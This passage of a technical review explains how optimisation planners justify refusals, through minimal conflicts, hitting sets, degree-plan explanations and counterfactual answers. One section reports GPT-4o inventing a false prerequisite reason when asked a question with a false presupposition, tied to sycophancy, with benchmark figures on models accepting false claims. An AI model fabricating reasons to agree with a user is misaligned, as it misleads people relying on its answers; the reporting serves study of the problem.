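The first four inequalities must have the same multiplier, s, so that a, b and c cancel. The last two must have the same multiplier, t, so that e cancels. The right-hand sides then add to −2s − t, which must equal −1. Since s and t can't be negative, the possible multipliers form a line segment. At one end, s is 1/2 and t is 0, which gives the conflict between the three jobs and the opening hours. At the other end, s is 0 and t is 1, which gives the conflict between A's finishing time and the closing rule. Points in between use all six inequalities, so they give a conflict that isn't minimal.

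To find the smallest conflict, we add a 0/1 variable z for each inequality and require its multiplier to be at most Mz, where M is large enough to allow the multipliers we need. An inequality can then have a non-zero multiplier only if its z is 1, so minimising the sum of the z variables minimises the number of inequalities. With M = 1, the answer for the workshop is the last two inequalities. If only B, C and the closing rule have non-zero weights, of 1, 1 and 5, the answer is the first four inequalities, with a total weight of 2. The hitting-set method gives the same results.

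However, the 0/1 variables make the problem hard again. Amaldi and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a conflict within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, however large that multiple is.

A simpler method, which Mutapcic (2006) wrote as a short program, minimises the sum of the multipliers instead of the number of non-zero ones. It needs no whole-number variables and often finds a small conflict, but it can miss the smallest. In the workshop, the sum is 2 at every point on the segment, so the method may not return the smaller conflict. If we measured machine time in half-hours, the sum for the larger conflict would fall to 1, and the method would return that one.

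The multipliers can also miss conflicts that exist only because some variables must be whole numbers. In the version of the workshop with optional jobs, the best score with A is 8, but allowing fractions of jobs would raise it to about 9.67. If the manager insists on both A and a score of at least 9, no timetable is possible, but multipliers can't prove this. The hitting-set method can still explain the refusal because its checks can use a full MILP solver.

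### A preference order instead of weights

A designer may find it easier to rank the constraints than to give them numerical weights. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) uses such a ranking to find a minimal conflict made up of the most important constraints. It repeatedly splits the constraints into two groups, so that one check can eliminate many constraints. The method works with many kinds of solver and became the basis of the explanation feature in a major industrial constraint-programming tool, which has many applications in product configuration.

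A ranking doesn't allow trade-offs. If the closing rule ranks below all the jobs, QuickXplain returns {B, C}, and it would still avoid the closing rule if the other conflict contained 20 jobs. With weights of 1.5 for the closing rule and 1 for each job, {closing rule} has a lower total weight than {B, C}, even though it contains the heaviest constraint.

Weights can also reproduce a strict ranking if each constraint weighs twice as much as the one ranked just above it, and so outweighs all the more important constraints combined. QuickXplain needs only feasibility checks and no master program, so it is a good choice when the designer has a clear order of importance and doesn't mind a longer explanation.

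### From hours to minutes

The original program by Bogaerts and colleagues took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain a logic-grid puzzle. It looked for a minimal conflict for each fact separately and repeated the search with larger and larger sets of constraints to try to find a cheap one. The best version by Gamba and colleagues explained the pasta puzzle in 286 seconds and nine others in 23 to 137 seconds each. The first step never took more than four seconds, so a stuck player could reasonably ask it for a hint.

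This version saves time in two ways. It has a separate master program for each unexplained fact and always continues with the one with the lowest lower bound, so it spends little time on facts that are hard to explain. It also reuses corrections from earlier steps.

In a larger test with 403 puzzles, including Sudokus, the method finished 311, each within an hour. The others mostly had more facts to explain. A basic program that accepted any minimal conflict also finished 311, but it often missed much cheaper explanations. Gamba and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to the earlier puzzle programs, which did extra searches to avoid such poor results.

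The master program was usually the slowest part, taking between 87 and 99 per cent of the time when a simple method was used to grow the sets. Growing the sets more carefully and finding several corrections per round raised the number of puzzles the best version could finish from 272 to 311. For schedules, the checks may take a larger share of the time, because each one can mean solving a large MILP. Lera-Leri and colleagues used degree plans to test whether a smallest conflict is worth the extra time.

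*Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to explain why a whole problem is infeasible. Gamba and colleagues' method slows down when it has many facts to choose from, as in an infeasible schedule, where any limit on any variable could be the next step. Bleukx and colleagues start from the proof that the solver writes while it works. Their program removes steps about variables that the user never defined and replaces the solver's constraints with the user's own. It then works backwards from the end of the proof, dropping steps that no later step depends on and looking for the smallest set of reasons for each remaining step.

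They tested it on infeasible Sudokus, faulty models and 100 job-shop problems with deadlines that were too short. Even their slowest version was at least ten times faster than the best earlier method for such problems, and their fastest was about 100 times faster on the Sudokus and job shops. For the job shops, the version that gave the best explanations needed 2.2 steps on average, compared with 2.1 for the earlier method. The Sudoku explanations were clearly worse, with 63 steps instead of 37, and the hardest step used an average of 3.4 rules instead of 1.2.

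### Learning the weights from users

The algorithm guarantees the lowest cost, but this is only useful if the weights reflect what users prefer. Foschini and colleagues set the weights by showing users two explanations at a time and asking which they prefer. After each answer, their program raises the weights of features more common in the rejected explanation and lowers the weights of those more common in the preferred one.

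Suppose a user prefers the Sudoku explanation with eight cells and one rule to the one with four cells and three rules. The program first divides the cell counts by eight and the rule counts by three, the larger count in each case, so that cells don't matter more just because there are more of them. The preferred explanation then scores 1 for cells and 1/3 for rules, and the rejected one scores 1/2 and 1. At a learning rate of 1, the weight of cells falls by 1/2 and the weight of rules rises by 2/3. The actual program uses finer categories, such as whether a rule is about a row, a column or a block.

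The researchers tested this with 30 people. After each person had compared 10, 30 and 50 pairs, the program used that person's learned weights to explain the steps of a new Sudoku. The person then chose between these explanations and the smallest ones. After 10 comparisons, people preferred the smallest explanation 52 per cent of the time and the learned one 25 per cent. After 30, they preferred the learned explanation 71 per cent of the time and the smallest 11 per cent, with no preference in the remaining cases. Another 20 comparisons made little difference.

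Much of this success came from how the program chose the pairs. An older method often showed two explanations of which one was no worse in any respect, so the answer gave the program little information. After 30 comparisons with that method, people chose the learned explanation only 45 per cent of the time. The new method ensures that each explanation is better than the other in at least one way, and it focuses on features that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

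This is good evidence that the smallest explanation isn't always the one people like best. But the study didn't compare the learned weights with sensible hand-set ones, such as 60 for a rule and 1 for a cell, which might have done as well. It also measured only which explanations people preferred, not whether they understood them better or solved puzzles faster. Each participant's session, including the evaluation, took 45 to 90 minutes. Few employees would spend even part of that time to improve the explanation of one refused request, so an organisation would probably have to learn one set of weights from a few volunteers and use it for everyone.

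## University degree plans: from a minimal conflict to a written answer

A conflict is a set of constraints, but a student who asks why a course isn't in her fourth semester needs an answer in sentences. Lera-Leri and colleagues, at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona and the University of Southampton, have worked on every step from the question to the written answer. Their method X-MILP, published in July 2025, turns a question about the solution of a MILP into a minimal conflict and draws the conflict as a graph. Its successor, LLMxMIP (2026), uses a language model to turn the graph into a written explanation, and also covers problems with quadratic objectives or constraints.

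### Enforce and veto

The main example is a bachelor's degree in information and communication technology at Western Sydney University. It has 82 subjects, 16 of them compulsory, and seven majors. A student must complete at least one major, and she takes four subjects in each of six semesters. She also picks one of 118 jobs on a government list, and the planner looks for the plan that brings her skills closest to what the job requires.

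Lera-Leri and colleagues translate her question into one or two constraints. An enforce constraint requires something the best plan lacks, and a veto constraint forbids something it contains. In the table below, x(u, 4) is 1 if subject *u* is in semester 4 and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Constraint | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Why is *u* in semester 4? | x(u, 4) = 0 | veto |
| Why is *u* not in semester 4? | x(u, 4) = 1 | enforce |
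| Why is *u* not before semester 4? | x(u, 1) + x(u, 2) + x(u, 3) = 1 | enforce |
| Why are *u*, *v* and *w* all in semester 4? | x(u, 4) + x(v, 4) + x(w, 4) ≤ 2 | veto |
| Why is *u* in semester 4 instead of *v*? | x(u, 4) = 0 and x(v, 4) = 1 | both |

An expert has to write these templates for every new application. Degree plans have ten and project schedules have eight. Small choices in a template change the foil. For example, a manager might ask why three activities all finish on the same day. The foil could be a schedule in which at least one of them finishes on another day, or one in which all three do. The X-MILP paper has the first version in its table of templates and the second in its text. The second is harder to satisfy, so the planner may have to refuse it even when it could have granted the first.

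A language model could write the constraint instead, which would let people ask questions that no expert had foreseen. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, tried this with 24 optimisation models from fields such as manufacturing and transport. When someone asked why the plan included neither a steam boiler nor a furnace, the program added a constraint that required at least one of them and solved the model again. It answered 54.1 per cent of such why-not questions correctly with GPT-4o, 62.2 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 78.4 per cent with o3, a reasoning model. Newer models would very likely do better. But most of o3's errors, across all types of question, came from code or function calls that ran without trouble and did not match what the user had asked. The solver then correctly answers a different question, and the user has no easy way to notice. Vasileiou and Yeoh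 guard against this in their course planner by showing students the program's interpretation of their question and waiting for them to confirm it.

### The bound and the three results

The new constraint alone would catch only requests that are impossible. To catch those that would make the plan worse, Lera-Leri and colleagues add the bound from the workshop with optional jobs:

f(x) ≤ f*

Here f(x) is the quantity the planner minimises, and f* is its value in the best plan. If the planner maximises something, the sign is reversed. The solver now has the original constraints, the constraint from the question, and the bound, and it looks for any plan that meets them all. There are three possible results:

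| What the solver finds | How Lera-Leri and colleagues read it |
|---|---|
| no conflict | the request was as good as the recommended plan |
| a conflict without the bound | the request is impossible |
| a conflict with the bound | the request is possible but makes the plan worse |

The first two readings are safe. If there is no conflict, the solver can produce a plan that grants the request. If the conflict doesn't contain the bound, the hard constraints rule out the request regardless of its effect on the objective.

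The third reading is too strong. A conflict that contains the bound proves that no plan both grants the request and is as good as the best one, but that is also true when no plan grants the request at all. Suppose the workshop's jobs are still optional but the 17:00 closing rule is back in force, so job A can't run. One minimal conflict consists of the request and the closing rule, and another consists of the request, the limit on hours and the required score of 10. If the solver returns the second, the user will read that job A is possible but would lower the score, and may try to persuade the manager to accept a lower score, even though job A still couldn't run.

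This mistake is easy to avoid. A program that uses the deletion filter can test the bound first. If no plan exists without the bound, the filter discards the bound, and the conflict it returns proves that the request is impossible. If a plan exists, it shows that the request is possible. A program that uses a solver's built-in routine can make the same check with one extra run.

### Eight reasons against semester 4

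The student in the main example wants to become a software engineer. Her best plan includes these subjects, apart from Object Oriented Programming, which it leaves out:

| Subject | Semester in the best plan | Offered in | Needs first | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming Fundamentals | 2 | both seasons | – | yes |
| Programming Techniques | 4 | spring | Programming Fundamentals | yes |
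| Object Oriented Programming | – | spring | Programming Fundamentals | no |
| Operating Systems Programming | 5 | autumn | either of the two above | yes |

Semesters 1, 3 and 5 are in autumn, and semesters 2, 4 and 6 in spring. She asks, "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" The program enforces this, and the solver returns a conflict with the request and eight reasons. The bound isn't among them, so the request is impossible. The eight reasons fit together like this:

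1. A student can take Programming Fundamentals only once, so if it is in semester 4, she hasn't taken it earlier.
2. Programming Techniques must come after it, in semester 5 or 6.
3. Object Oriented Programming must also come after it, in semester 5 or 6.
4. The university doesn't teach Programming Techniques in autumn, which leaves semester 6.
5. It doesn't teach Object Oriented Programming in autumn either, which again leaves semester 6.
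6. Operating Systems Programming must come after one of these two, so it would have to wait until semester 7.
7. The university doesn't teach Operating Systems Programming in spring.
8. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.

The degree has no semester 7, so the plan fails. This argument doesn't use the seventh reason, so we can drop it. Alternatively, we can keep the seventh and drop the fourth and fifth. Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming could then be in semester 5, so Operating Systems Programming could be in semester 6 at the earliest. Semester 6 is in spring, when the university doesn't teach that course. Six of the eight reasons are therefore enough, even though the eight came from a minimal conflict.

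This can happen because the solver works with inequalities rather than sentences. "Programming Fundamentals before Programming Techniques" is one rule to a student, but the model has a separate inequality for each semester in which she might take Programming Techniques. The conflict contains the inequalities for semesters 2 and 4. The autumn semesters are excluded by a single inequality, the rule about when the university teaches the subject. The eight reasons stand for 11 inequalities.

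The program could replace the two autumn rules with the semester-3 inequalities for the same two subjects. The conflict would still have 11 inequalities, but they would translate into six sentences instead of eight. Even an algorithm that finds the smallest conflict would treat the two versions as equal if it counts inequalities. Removing and restoring whole rules instead of single inequalities would help, because "minimal" would then refer to what the student will read.

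The printed inequalities also have a gap. The prerequisite rules begin with semester 2, so they don't stop the planner from putting Operating Systems Programming in semester 1, before the student has taken anything. The request and all 11 inequalities, as printed, can therefore be met together. The rules as stated in words clearly forbid such a plan, and the refusal is correct. But a minimal conflict is a proof about the model, so anyone who relies on it has to trust that the model matches the worded rules.

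### The graph of reasons

Lera-Leri and colleagues turn the conflict into a graph to show how the reasons are related. Each constraint is a node, and a line joins two constraints if they share a variable. An expert writes a sentence for each kind of constraint, such as "Subject *u* is compulsory", and the program fills in the names to produce the graph of reasons.

In the example, the request is linked only to the rule that a student can take a subject only once. The request concerns Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, while the prerequisite inequalities concern whether the student took it in semesters 1 to 3, and only this rule mentions both. From the rule, lines lead to the two subjects that need Programming Fundamentals, then to Operating Systems Programming.

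The graph of a minimal conflict is always connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any reason to any other. If it weren't, the constraints would fall into two groups, P and Q, with no variable in common. Every smaller part of a minimal conflict is feasible, so there would be values for P's variables that meet P's constraints and values for Q's variables that meet Q's. Because the groups share no variables, using both sets of values at once would meet every constraint in the conflict. This is impossible because the conflict is infeasible.

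The proof works only if the conflict is minimal. For example, the six workshop inequalities in the previous section contain two separate minimal conflicts, and they form a graph in two pieces. If a program draws a graph in several pieces, it has either combined separate conflicts or included reasons that don't contribute to the conflict.

However, it helps only a little that the graph is connected. Its lines have no direction, so it doesn't show which reason to read first or what follows from it, whereas the nested explanations for logic puzzles do. The lines are also less informative when the conflict includes the bound on the objective. A degree plan's objective depends on the skills from nearly every subject, so the bound shares variables with almost all the other constraints and is linked to them. This is less of a problem in project schedules, where the objective is the finishing time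 of the last activity and the bound is linked only to constraints that mention that activity.

### How long an explanation takes

Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how long CPLEX took to find a conflict on two kinds of problem. The first was project scheduling, with 1,440 standard test problems of 30, 60 or 90 activities that compete for limited resources. They asked eight types of question about each problem. In one example, the shortest possible project took 43 units of time, and they asked why activity 24 did not finish before time 41.

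The median time was 3.3 seconds to find a conflict and 31.2 seconds to find the best schedule. More than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. For degree plans, the solver found most plans and most conflicts in about a hundredth of a second each.

For the satellite scheduler, by contrast, a single explanation took much longer to compute than the schedule. One likely reason for the difference is that Khan's deletion filter runs the solver once for every constraint, whereas CPLEX has its own heuristics for finding conflicts. Another possible reason is that enforcing a request often leads to a contradiction quickly, whereas proving that a schedule is the best requires the solver to rule out every better one.

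Results were less encouraging for the second kind of problem, combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of goods and the auctioneer chooses the bids that bring in the most money without selling anything twice. A bidder might ask why she lost. With 20 or 50 bids, an answer took at most a fiftieth of a second on average. With 100 or 200 bids, it took under a second for two of the four families of auctions that the researchers generated, but for one called "regions" it took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as deciding who had won. With 500 or 1,000 bids, three of the four families were hard.

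The time needed to find an answer also depends on the type of question. "Why is this subject not in my plan?" took far longer to answer than any other question about degrees, and "Why does this activity not finish before time *t*?" was among the slowest for projects. Lera-Leri and colleagues don't know why. Both questions leave the solver free to choose the semester or the time, which gives it more plans to rule out, but so do some of the faster questions.

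### What the smallest conflict is worth

CPLEX is not guaranteed to return the smallest conflict. To measure the difference, the researchers answered the same questions about projects and auctions with an adapted version of FORQES, the hitting-set algorithm that Gamba and colleagues later extended to weighted conflicts. The conflict from CPLEX was as small as possible in about 70 per cent of cases, and the smallest conflict was shorter by more than two constraints in only 7 per cent. FORQES took about 40,000 times as long as CPLEX on average.

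The researchers conclude that the smallest conflict isn't worth the wait, which is surely right for a student with a question. The factor of 40,000 needs careful interpretation, though. They stopped every run after ten hours, so a ratio that large is possible only if CPLEX finished in less than a second. The average must therefore depend heavily on questions that were very easy for CPLEX.

It also reflects one particular program, whose published code, according to Fischetti, solves the hitting-set problem from scratch in every round. When only linear constraints could be removed, his own version of the algorithm found a smallest conflict and proved it was smallest in almost all runs on the competition problems he tried. It rarely did so when limits on variables and whole-number requirements could also be removed. In that harder setting, even his improved method closed the gap on only about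 half of 30 problems.

The comparison is also based on the number of constraints in the model, but readers care about the number of sentences. In the degree example, two conflicts with the same number of inequalities gave explanations of six and eight reasons. Working on how the inequalities are grouped into rules would probably shorten explanations more than working on a better search.

### From reasons to sentences

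X-MILP produces the graph but no written explanation. In LLMxMIP, a language model receives a description of the planning problem, part of the best plan, the student's question, the reasons as numbered sentences, and a list of the links between them. It must then write a brief explanation without listing the reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues used GPT-4o, which topped a public ranking of language models when they ran the test in March 2025.

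They compared this with a second version of the instructions that gave the same reasons without the links. For each kind of problem, they generated 65 pairs of explanations and counted how many of the reasons each explanation mentioned. They also used the Gunning fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words.

| | Degrees: with graph | Degrees: list only | Projects: with graph | Projects: list only |
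|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Fog index | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

For conflicts with fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o did well with either version. The graph helped most when there were between five and ten.

For the question about semester 4, GPT-4o's answer included all eight reasons when it was given the graph. With the list, its answer included only three: the student can take Programming Fundamentals only once, and she must take it before Programming Techniques and before Object Oriented Programming. It also included a vague remark that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken". None of this shows that semester 4 is too late, because she could still take Programming Techniques in semester 6. The answer also omits Operating Systems Programming, the compulsory subject that no longer fits.

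The graph made a difference for this model, but it's hard to be sure that the links were responsible, because the two versions also had the reasons in a different order. With the graph, the reasons began at the request and roughly followed the chain of prerequisites. The plain list grouped them by type, with all the season rules before the prerequisite rules. Testing a plain list in the graph's order would have separated the two effects.

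The share of reasons mentioned is also an imperfect measure of a good explanation. A text with only the six necessary reasons would be a complete argument but would score 75 per cent. Neither this measure nor the fog index counts false statements. A program that printed the expert's sentences would mention every reason each time, with no language model and no risk of invention. The argument for using a model is that people would rather read a paragraph, but the test doesn't compare the paragraphs with the printed sentences. The paragraphs are also hard to read. A fog index of nearly 21 corresponds to almost 21 years of education, about the level of someone finishing a doctorate, although names like "Operating Systems Programming" account for part of the score.

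Students have not yet judged the explanations, but Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to ask those on the degree how satisfying, useful and complete they find them. Another planning project, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), has already run a study with 131 people to test explanations worded by a language model.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably leave out fewer reasons when given a plain list of eight. If so, the graph may matter less for wording the answer, but it would still help to order the reasons sensibly and check that they belong together.

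### A reason for something that wasn't so

Lera-Leri and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the plan and the data about the subjects, without any result from the solver, and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. There was no reason, because the planner had returned one of two plans that matched the student's chosen job equally well. In the other, she would take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, Programming Techniques in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5.

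GPT-4o replied that placing Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 "would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects" that came earlier in the plan. This is false because the earliest subject that needs Programming Fundamentals is in semester 4. A student who believed this answer would rule out semester 3 even though it was available.

The question "Why not semester 3?" presupposes that something rules out semester 3. A language model that accepts this will look for an obstacle and may make one up. Lera-Leri and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. LLMxMIP avoids the problem because the solver first checks whether there is a conflict. If there is none, the program answers that semester 3 would be just as good, and it can produce a plan to prove it.

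This was one question to one model, but larger tests of false presuppositions point the same way for models of that period. In *BrokenMath*, a benchmark of 2025 competition problems altered to be false, GPT-5 was the best model and still went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested reasoning models current in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. The models left between 26 and 42 per cent of false claims unchallenged, and between 37 and 70 per cent when the user demanded an article supporting the claim.

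The best models have since improved a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asks models to prove mathematical statements that recent research has refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra didn't claim to have proved a false statement in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. But no model with openly available weights scored better than a program that always declined to answer would have, and a university might well choose an open-weight model to keep student data on its own computers.

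These statements are far harder to judge than a six-semester plan, and a leading model would probably now get the semester-3 question right, especially if it could run a solver. But if the model answered only that it couldn't find a reason, the student still wouldn't know whether she could move the course. The solver can determine this for a degree plan in about a hundredth of a second, so it makes sense to run it first, whichever model writes the answer.

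### Worse by whose measure?

Suppose the student asks instead why the plan has Cybersecurity and not Computational Finance. Lera-Leri and colleagues would like to answer that the skills from Computational Finance aren't relevant to her job, while Cybersecurity teaches vulnerability research, which the job requires. This is a good explanation, but the conflict can contain only the bound, a single inequality that combines all the skills. A language model would therefore have to work out from the other data which skill made the difference, and the method was meant to avoid relying on the model for that kind of reasoning. The published sentence templates don't help, because they cover the hard constraints but not the bound.

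One solution is to replace the bound on the objective with a separate requirement for each skill, that the new plan come at least as close to the job's level as the best plan does. A conflict could then include "vulnerability research at the level of the best plan" as a reason. It would prove something slightly different, that no plan can include Computational Finance without falling behind the best plan in at least one of the skills in the conflict. The loss might be small, or a gain in another skill might make up for it, but the student would know what she was giving up.

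She might also want to know how much worse the plan would be, which Lera-Leri and colleagues deliberately leave out. Chen and colleagues report the increase in cost but not which constraints cause it. In their example, building the boiler raises the lowest possible cost from $673,000 to $1.329 million. A manager would surely want that figure. A student would get less from being told how much her plan's distance from the job had risen, since that distance has no everyday unit. If the solver is fast, a program can give both the reasons and how much worse the plan would be, and the reader can ignore whichever doesn't help.

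Lera-Leri and colleagues also describe their explanations as "selected", a quality Miller found in the explanations people give each other. But Miller meant that people pick one or two causes out of many. Eight reasons, or even six, are a proof, and a student adviser would more likely just tell her that she wouldn't have time for Operating Systems Programming, which she has to pass. The full conflict is useful as backing if she doubts the short answer.

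Whether a result is "worse" depends on whose objective the planner uses. In the auction, a losing bid is worse for the seller, not for the bidder. In the degree plan, the objective is the student's own, because she chose the job. But she may also want to study with friends, keep a day free for paid work or leave the hardest subject until last, and the planner counts none of these. When an objective adds up the wishes of many people, as in an office or a workshop, a conflict that contains the bound doesn't identify who would lose.

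## What would have had to be different: counterfactual answers

When a request is possible but would make the plan worse, a minimal conflict doesn't show the user how close she came or what would have made the difference. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced the requested outcome. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, give the example of a patient who asks why her appointment is in three months rather than next month. Her medical acuity, a number for how urgent her case is, was 3. If it had been 5, the system would have given her an appointment next month.

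A minimal correction also shows what would have to change, but it removes whole requirements, or in a later case whole goals, to make an impossible request possible. Korikov and his co-authors change numbers in the objective to make a possible request the best choice. Their method doesn't work when no plan can include the request, because making a job more valuable doesn't make it possible to include.

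### The nearest objective

Ordinary optimisation starts with an objective and looks for the best plan. Inverse optimisation starts with a plan and looks for the objective closest to the real one that would make this plan the best. If c is the list of values in the real objective and p is the given plan, the task is to find new values d that

minimise |d₁ − c₁| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|, subject to d·p ≥ d·x for every plan x that meets the constraints

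Korikov and colleagues require only that some plan containing job A is best under the new values, because a user who asks for job A doesn't mind which other jobs run. They let only that user's own value change, because she may not know or control anyone else's, and because the answer would otherwise reveal private information.

In the workshop with optional jobs, A is worth 3 points, and the best score is 10 without A and 8 with it. Each point added to A's value adds a point to every timetable that includes A and doesn't change the others, so the two best scores are equal when A is worth 5. In general, the value needed for a tie is the old value plus the points lost by granting the request.

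Calculating how much more a request would have had to be worth takes only one extra run of the solver, with the request enforced. Khan's satellite scheduler uses the same run to report how much value the schedule would lose by including a rejected order. That loss equals the extra value the order would have needed, so "Adding job A would displace job B and lose 2 points" can be restated as "job A would have run if it had been worth 5 points instead of 3". The second version describes the user's own job and leaves out job B.

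Answering the patient's question takes more runs. Her planner multiplies each patient's acuity by the time of their appointment and minimises the total, so raising her acuity changes the total for every plan, including those that make her wait. But Korikov and colleagues prove that if a given acuity would bring her appointment forward, any higher one would too. A program can therefore test a value in the middle of the range, discard half the range and repeat. With 1,000 possible values, this takes about ten rounds.

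### The cutting-plane algorithm

*Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming* (Korikov and Beck, 2021) extended the method to questions about several things at once. In its example, a customer asks why order A won't arrive in two days and order B in five. The answer might be that she can have those dates if she raises A's priority from level 1 to level 3, for $50, and B's from level 1 to level 4, for $30.

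With two numbers to change, the program can't simply add the loss to one of them. It first enforces the requested dates and finds the best plan that includes them. It then solves the inverse problem for this plan with a cutting-plane algorithm, which adds conditions one at a time as it discovers that they matter:

1. Find the values closest to the real ones under which the chosen plan is at least as good as every rival found so far. At the start there are no rivals.
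2. Solve the ordinary planning problem with these values.
3. If no plan beats the chosen one, stop.
4. If a plan does, add it to the rivals and go back to step 1.

In the workshop, the chosen plan could be A with B, and only A's value may change:

| Round | A's value | Score of A with B | Best timetable at these values | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | B with C, 10 points | adds B with C as a rival |
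| 2 | 5 | 10 | no timetable scores more than 10 | stops |

The result is the smallest change because step 1 uses only some of the conditions, and the others also hold when the algorithm stops. The hitting-set method finds the lowest-weight conflict for the same reason.

The program can choose the best plan that grants the request before it knows the new priorities, because all such plans have the same dates for orders A and B, and only those two orders' priorities may change. Any change therefore shifts the scores of all these plans by the same amount, so the best of them stays the best. This argument fails if other customers' priorities can change, or if the customer asks for delivery within two days instead of on the second day.

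Korikov and Beck tested several versions on two kinds of problem. In the first, the planner chose the most valuable items that fit a limited capacity, as in the workshop. With 20 to 40 items, the best version answered all 180 questions within the limit of five minutes each. In the second, the planner scheduled jobs on one machine when some jobs couldn't start until later. Many questions about these schedules had no answer: 8 of 60 with five jobs, 39 of 60 with ten, and at least 45 of 60 with fifteen. In each case a schedule with the requested times existed, but no priorities for the jobs in question would have made it the best one. A customer who can change only the urgency of her own orders may therefore have no way to get exactly the times she wants.

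The researchers acknowledge that such a result isn't much use to her. A minimal conflict is more reliable in this respect, because one always exists when a request would make the plan worse.

### Weak and strong counterfactuals

Korikov and colleagues exclude requests that tie with the recommended plan, because it would be unsatisfying to hear that the choice depended on "arbitrary details of the algorithm". But their formula for yes-or-no decisions produces a tie every time. For example, when job A is worth 5 points, the pairs AB, AC and BC all score 10. The solver could still return BC, so telling the user that A would have run is too strong a claim, which matters if she has paid to raise A's value.

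Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, distinguish two kinds of answer. In a weak counterfactual, at least one of the best plans for the changed problem grants the request, while in a strong counterfactual, all of them do. For job A, the smallest weak counterfactual is a value of 5. If values must be whole numbers, the smallest strong one is 6, because A with either B or C then scores 11, and B with C scores 10. If fractions are allowed, any value above 5 is enough, so there is no smallest strong counterfactual. Engelhardt and colleagues use whole numbers partly to avoid this problem.

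A planner could also promise to break ties in the asker's favour, and the weak answer would then be safe to act on.

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, make a similar distinction for planners that look for a sequence of actions. An "existential" scenario is a smallest change to the problem after which at least one valid plan does what the user wants, and a "universal" scenario is a smallest change after which every valid plan does. For example, if the user wants every plan to return a delivery truck to the depot, adding that condition to the goal is enough. Both definitions cover all valid plans, not only the best ones. Finding such a change is often no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than finding a plan.

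### When the constraints may change too

The user of the workshop may not be able to change what job A is worth, but she may be able to shorten it. If A took two hours instead of four, all three jobs would fit into the eight hours, for a score of 13. This is a strong counterfactual, and no job would be left out. Korikov's methods can't find it because they change only the objective.

Changing a constraint is harder because it changes which plans are possible. A rival plan that the algorithm found in an earlier round may no longer be possible, so the program can't simply require the chosen plan to beat it. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore go through the possible values of the objective one at a time. For each value, their algorithm looks for the smallest change to the constraint that allows a plan with the request at that value and rules out every better plan. The algorithm then returns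 the smallest of these changes.

Even deciding whether a counterfactual exists has been proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete, including when only one constraint may change. Finding the conflict with the lowest total weight in a logic puzzle is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The paper's algorithms let only one constraint change, because the version for several was impractical even on very small problems.

The tests used 960 problems in which a planner must choose the cheapest set of items that meets a demand, from 10 to 40 available items. The algorithms could change the amount that each item supplies by up to 5 per cent. They found the smallest counterfactual for 668 problems and reported that 250 had none within these limits. The remaining 42, all with 30 or 40 items, were unfinished after ten hours. The counterfactuals found were usually tiny, with an average change of a quarter of a per cent.

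Larger problems can be easier to solve if little in them is allowed to change. In 44 route-finding problems on networks of 45 to 262 points, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would make the best route avoid a given point. They found an answer for 22 problems, taking 15 seconds on average and 63 at most. In five of the 22, no change was necessary because an equally good route already avoided the point.

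### Acting on the answer

The strongest argument for counterfactual answers is that people can use them without understanding the solver. In the example from Korikov and colleagues, the patient could accept the date, ask another doctor to reassess how urgent her case is, or argue that it is unfair for acuity to decide the matter this way. The customer with two orders has an even clearer choice, because each change has a price. Counterfactual answers also suit people who control the rules. In a small example from Engelhardt and colleagues, a city can keep traffic out of its centre with one minimal change, lowering the toll on another road by one unit.

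This form of answer has some legal support. When Korikov and colleagues wrote their paper, lawyers disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be an adequate explanation. It added that, for profiling of this kind, the national court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling permits counterfactual answers but doesn't require them. The right also covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects,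 which would rarely include refusing someone an hour on a machine.

A credit score depends on one person's data, whereas a planner's refusal also depends on what everyone else has asked for. This makes it harder to decide which inputs a counterfactual answer may change. If it may change any of them, the smallest change can leave the asker's own data untouched. In one of Engelhardt and colleagues' examples, items 1, 2 and 7 together supply 2,401 units and meet a demand of 2,358. The smallest change that brings in item 0 leaves item 0 as it is and reduces the other three by a total of 44 units, so they fall one unit short. If the items were suppliers, the rejected one would learn only that its competitors needed to have slightly less to offer. The same was true of five of the seven items left out of the plan.

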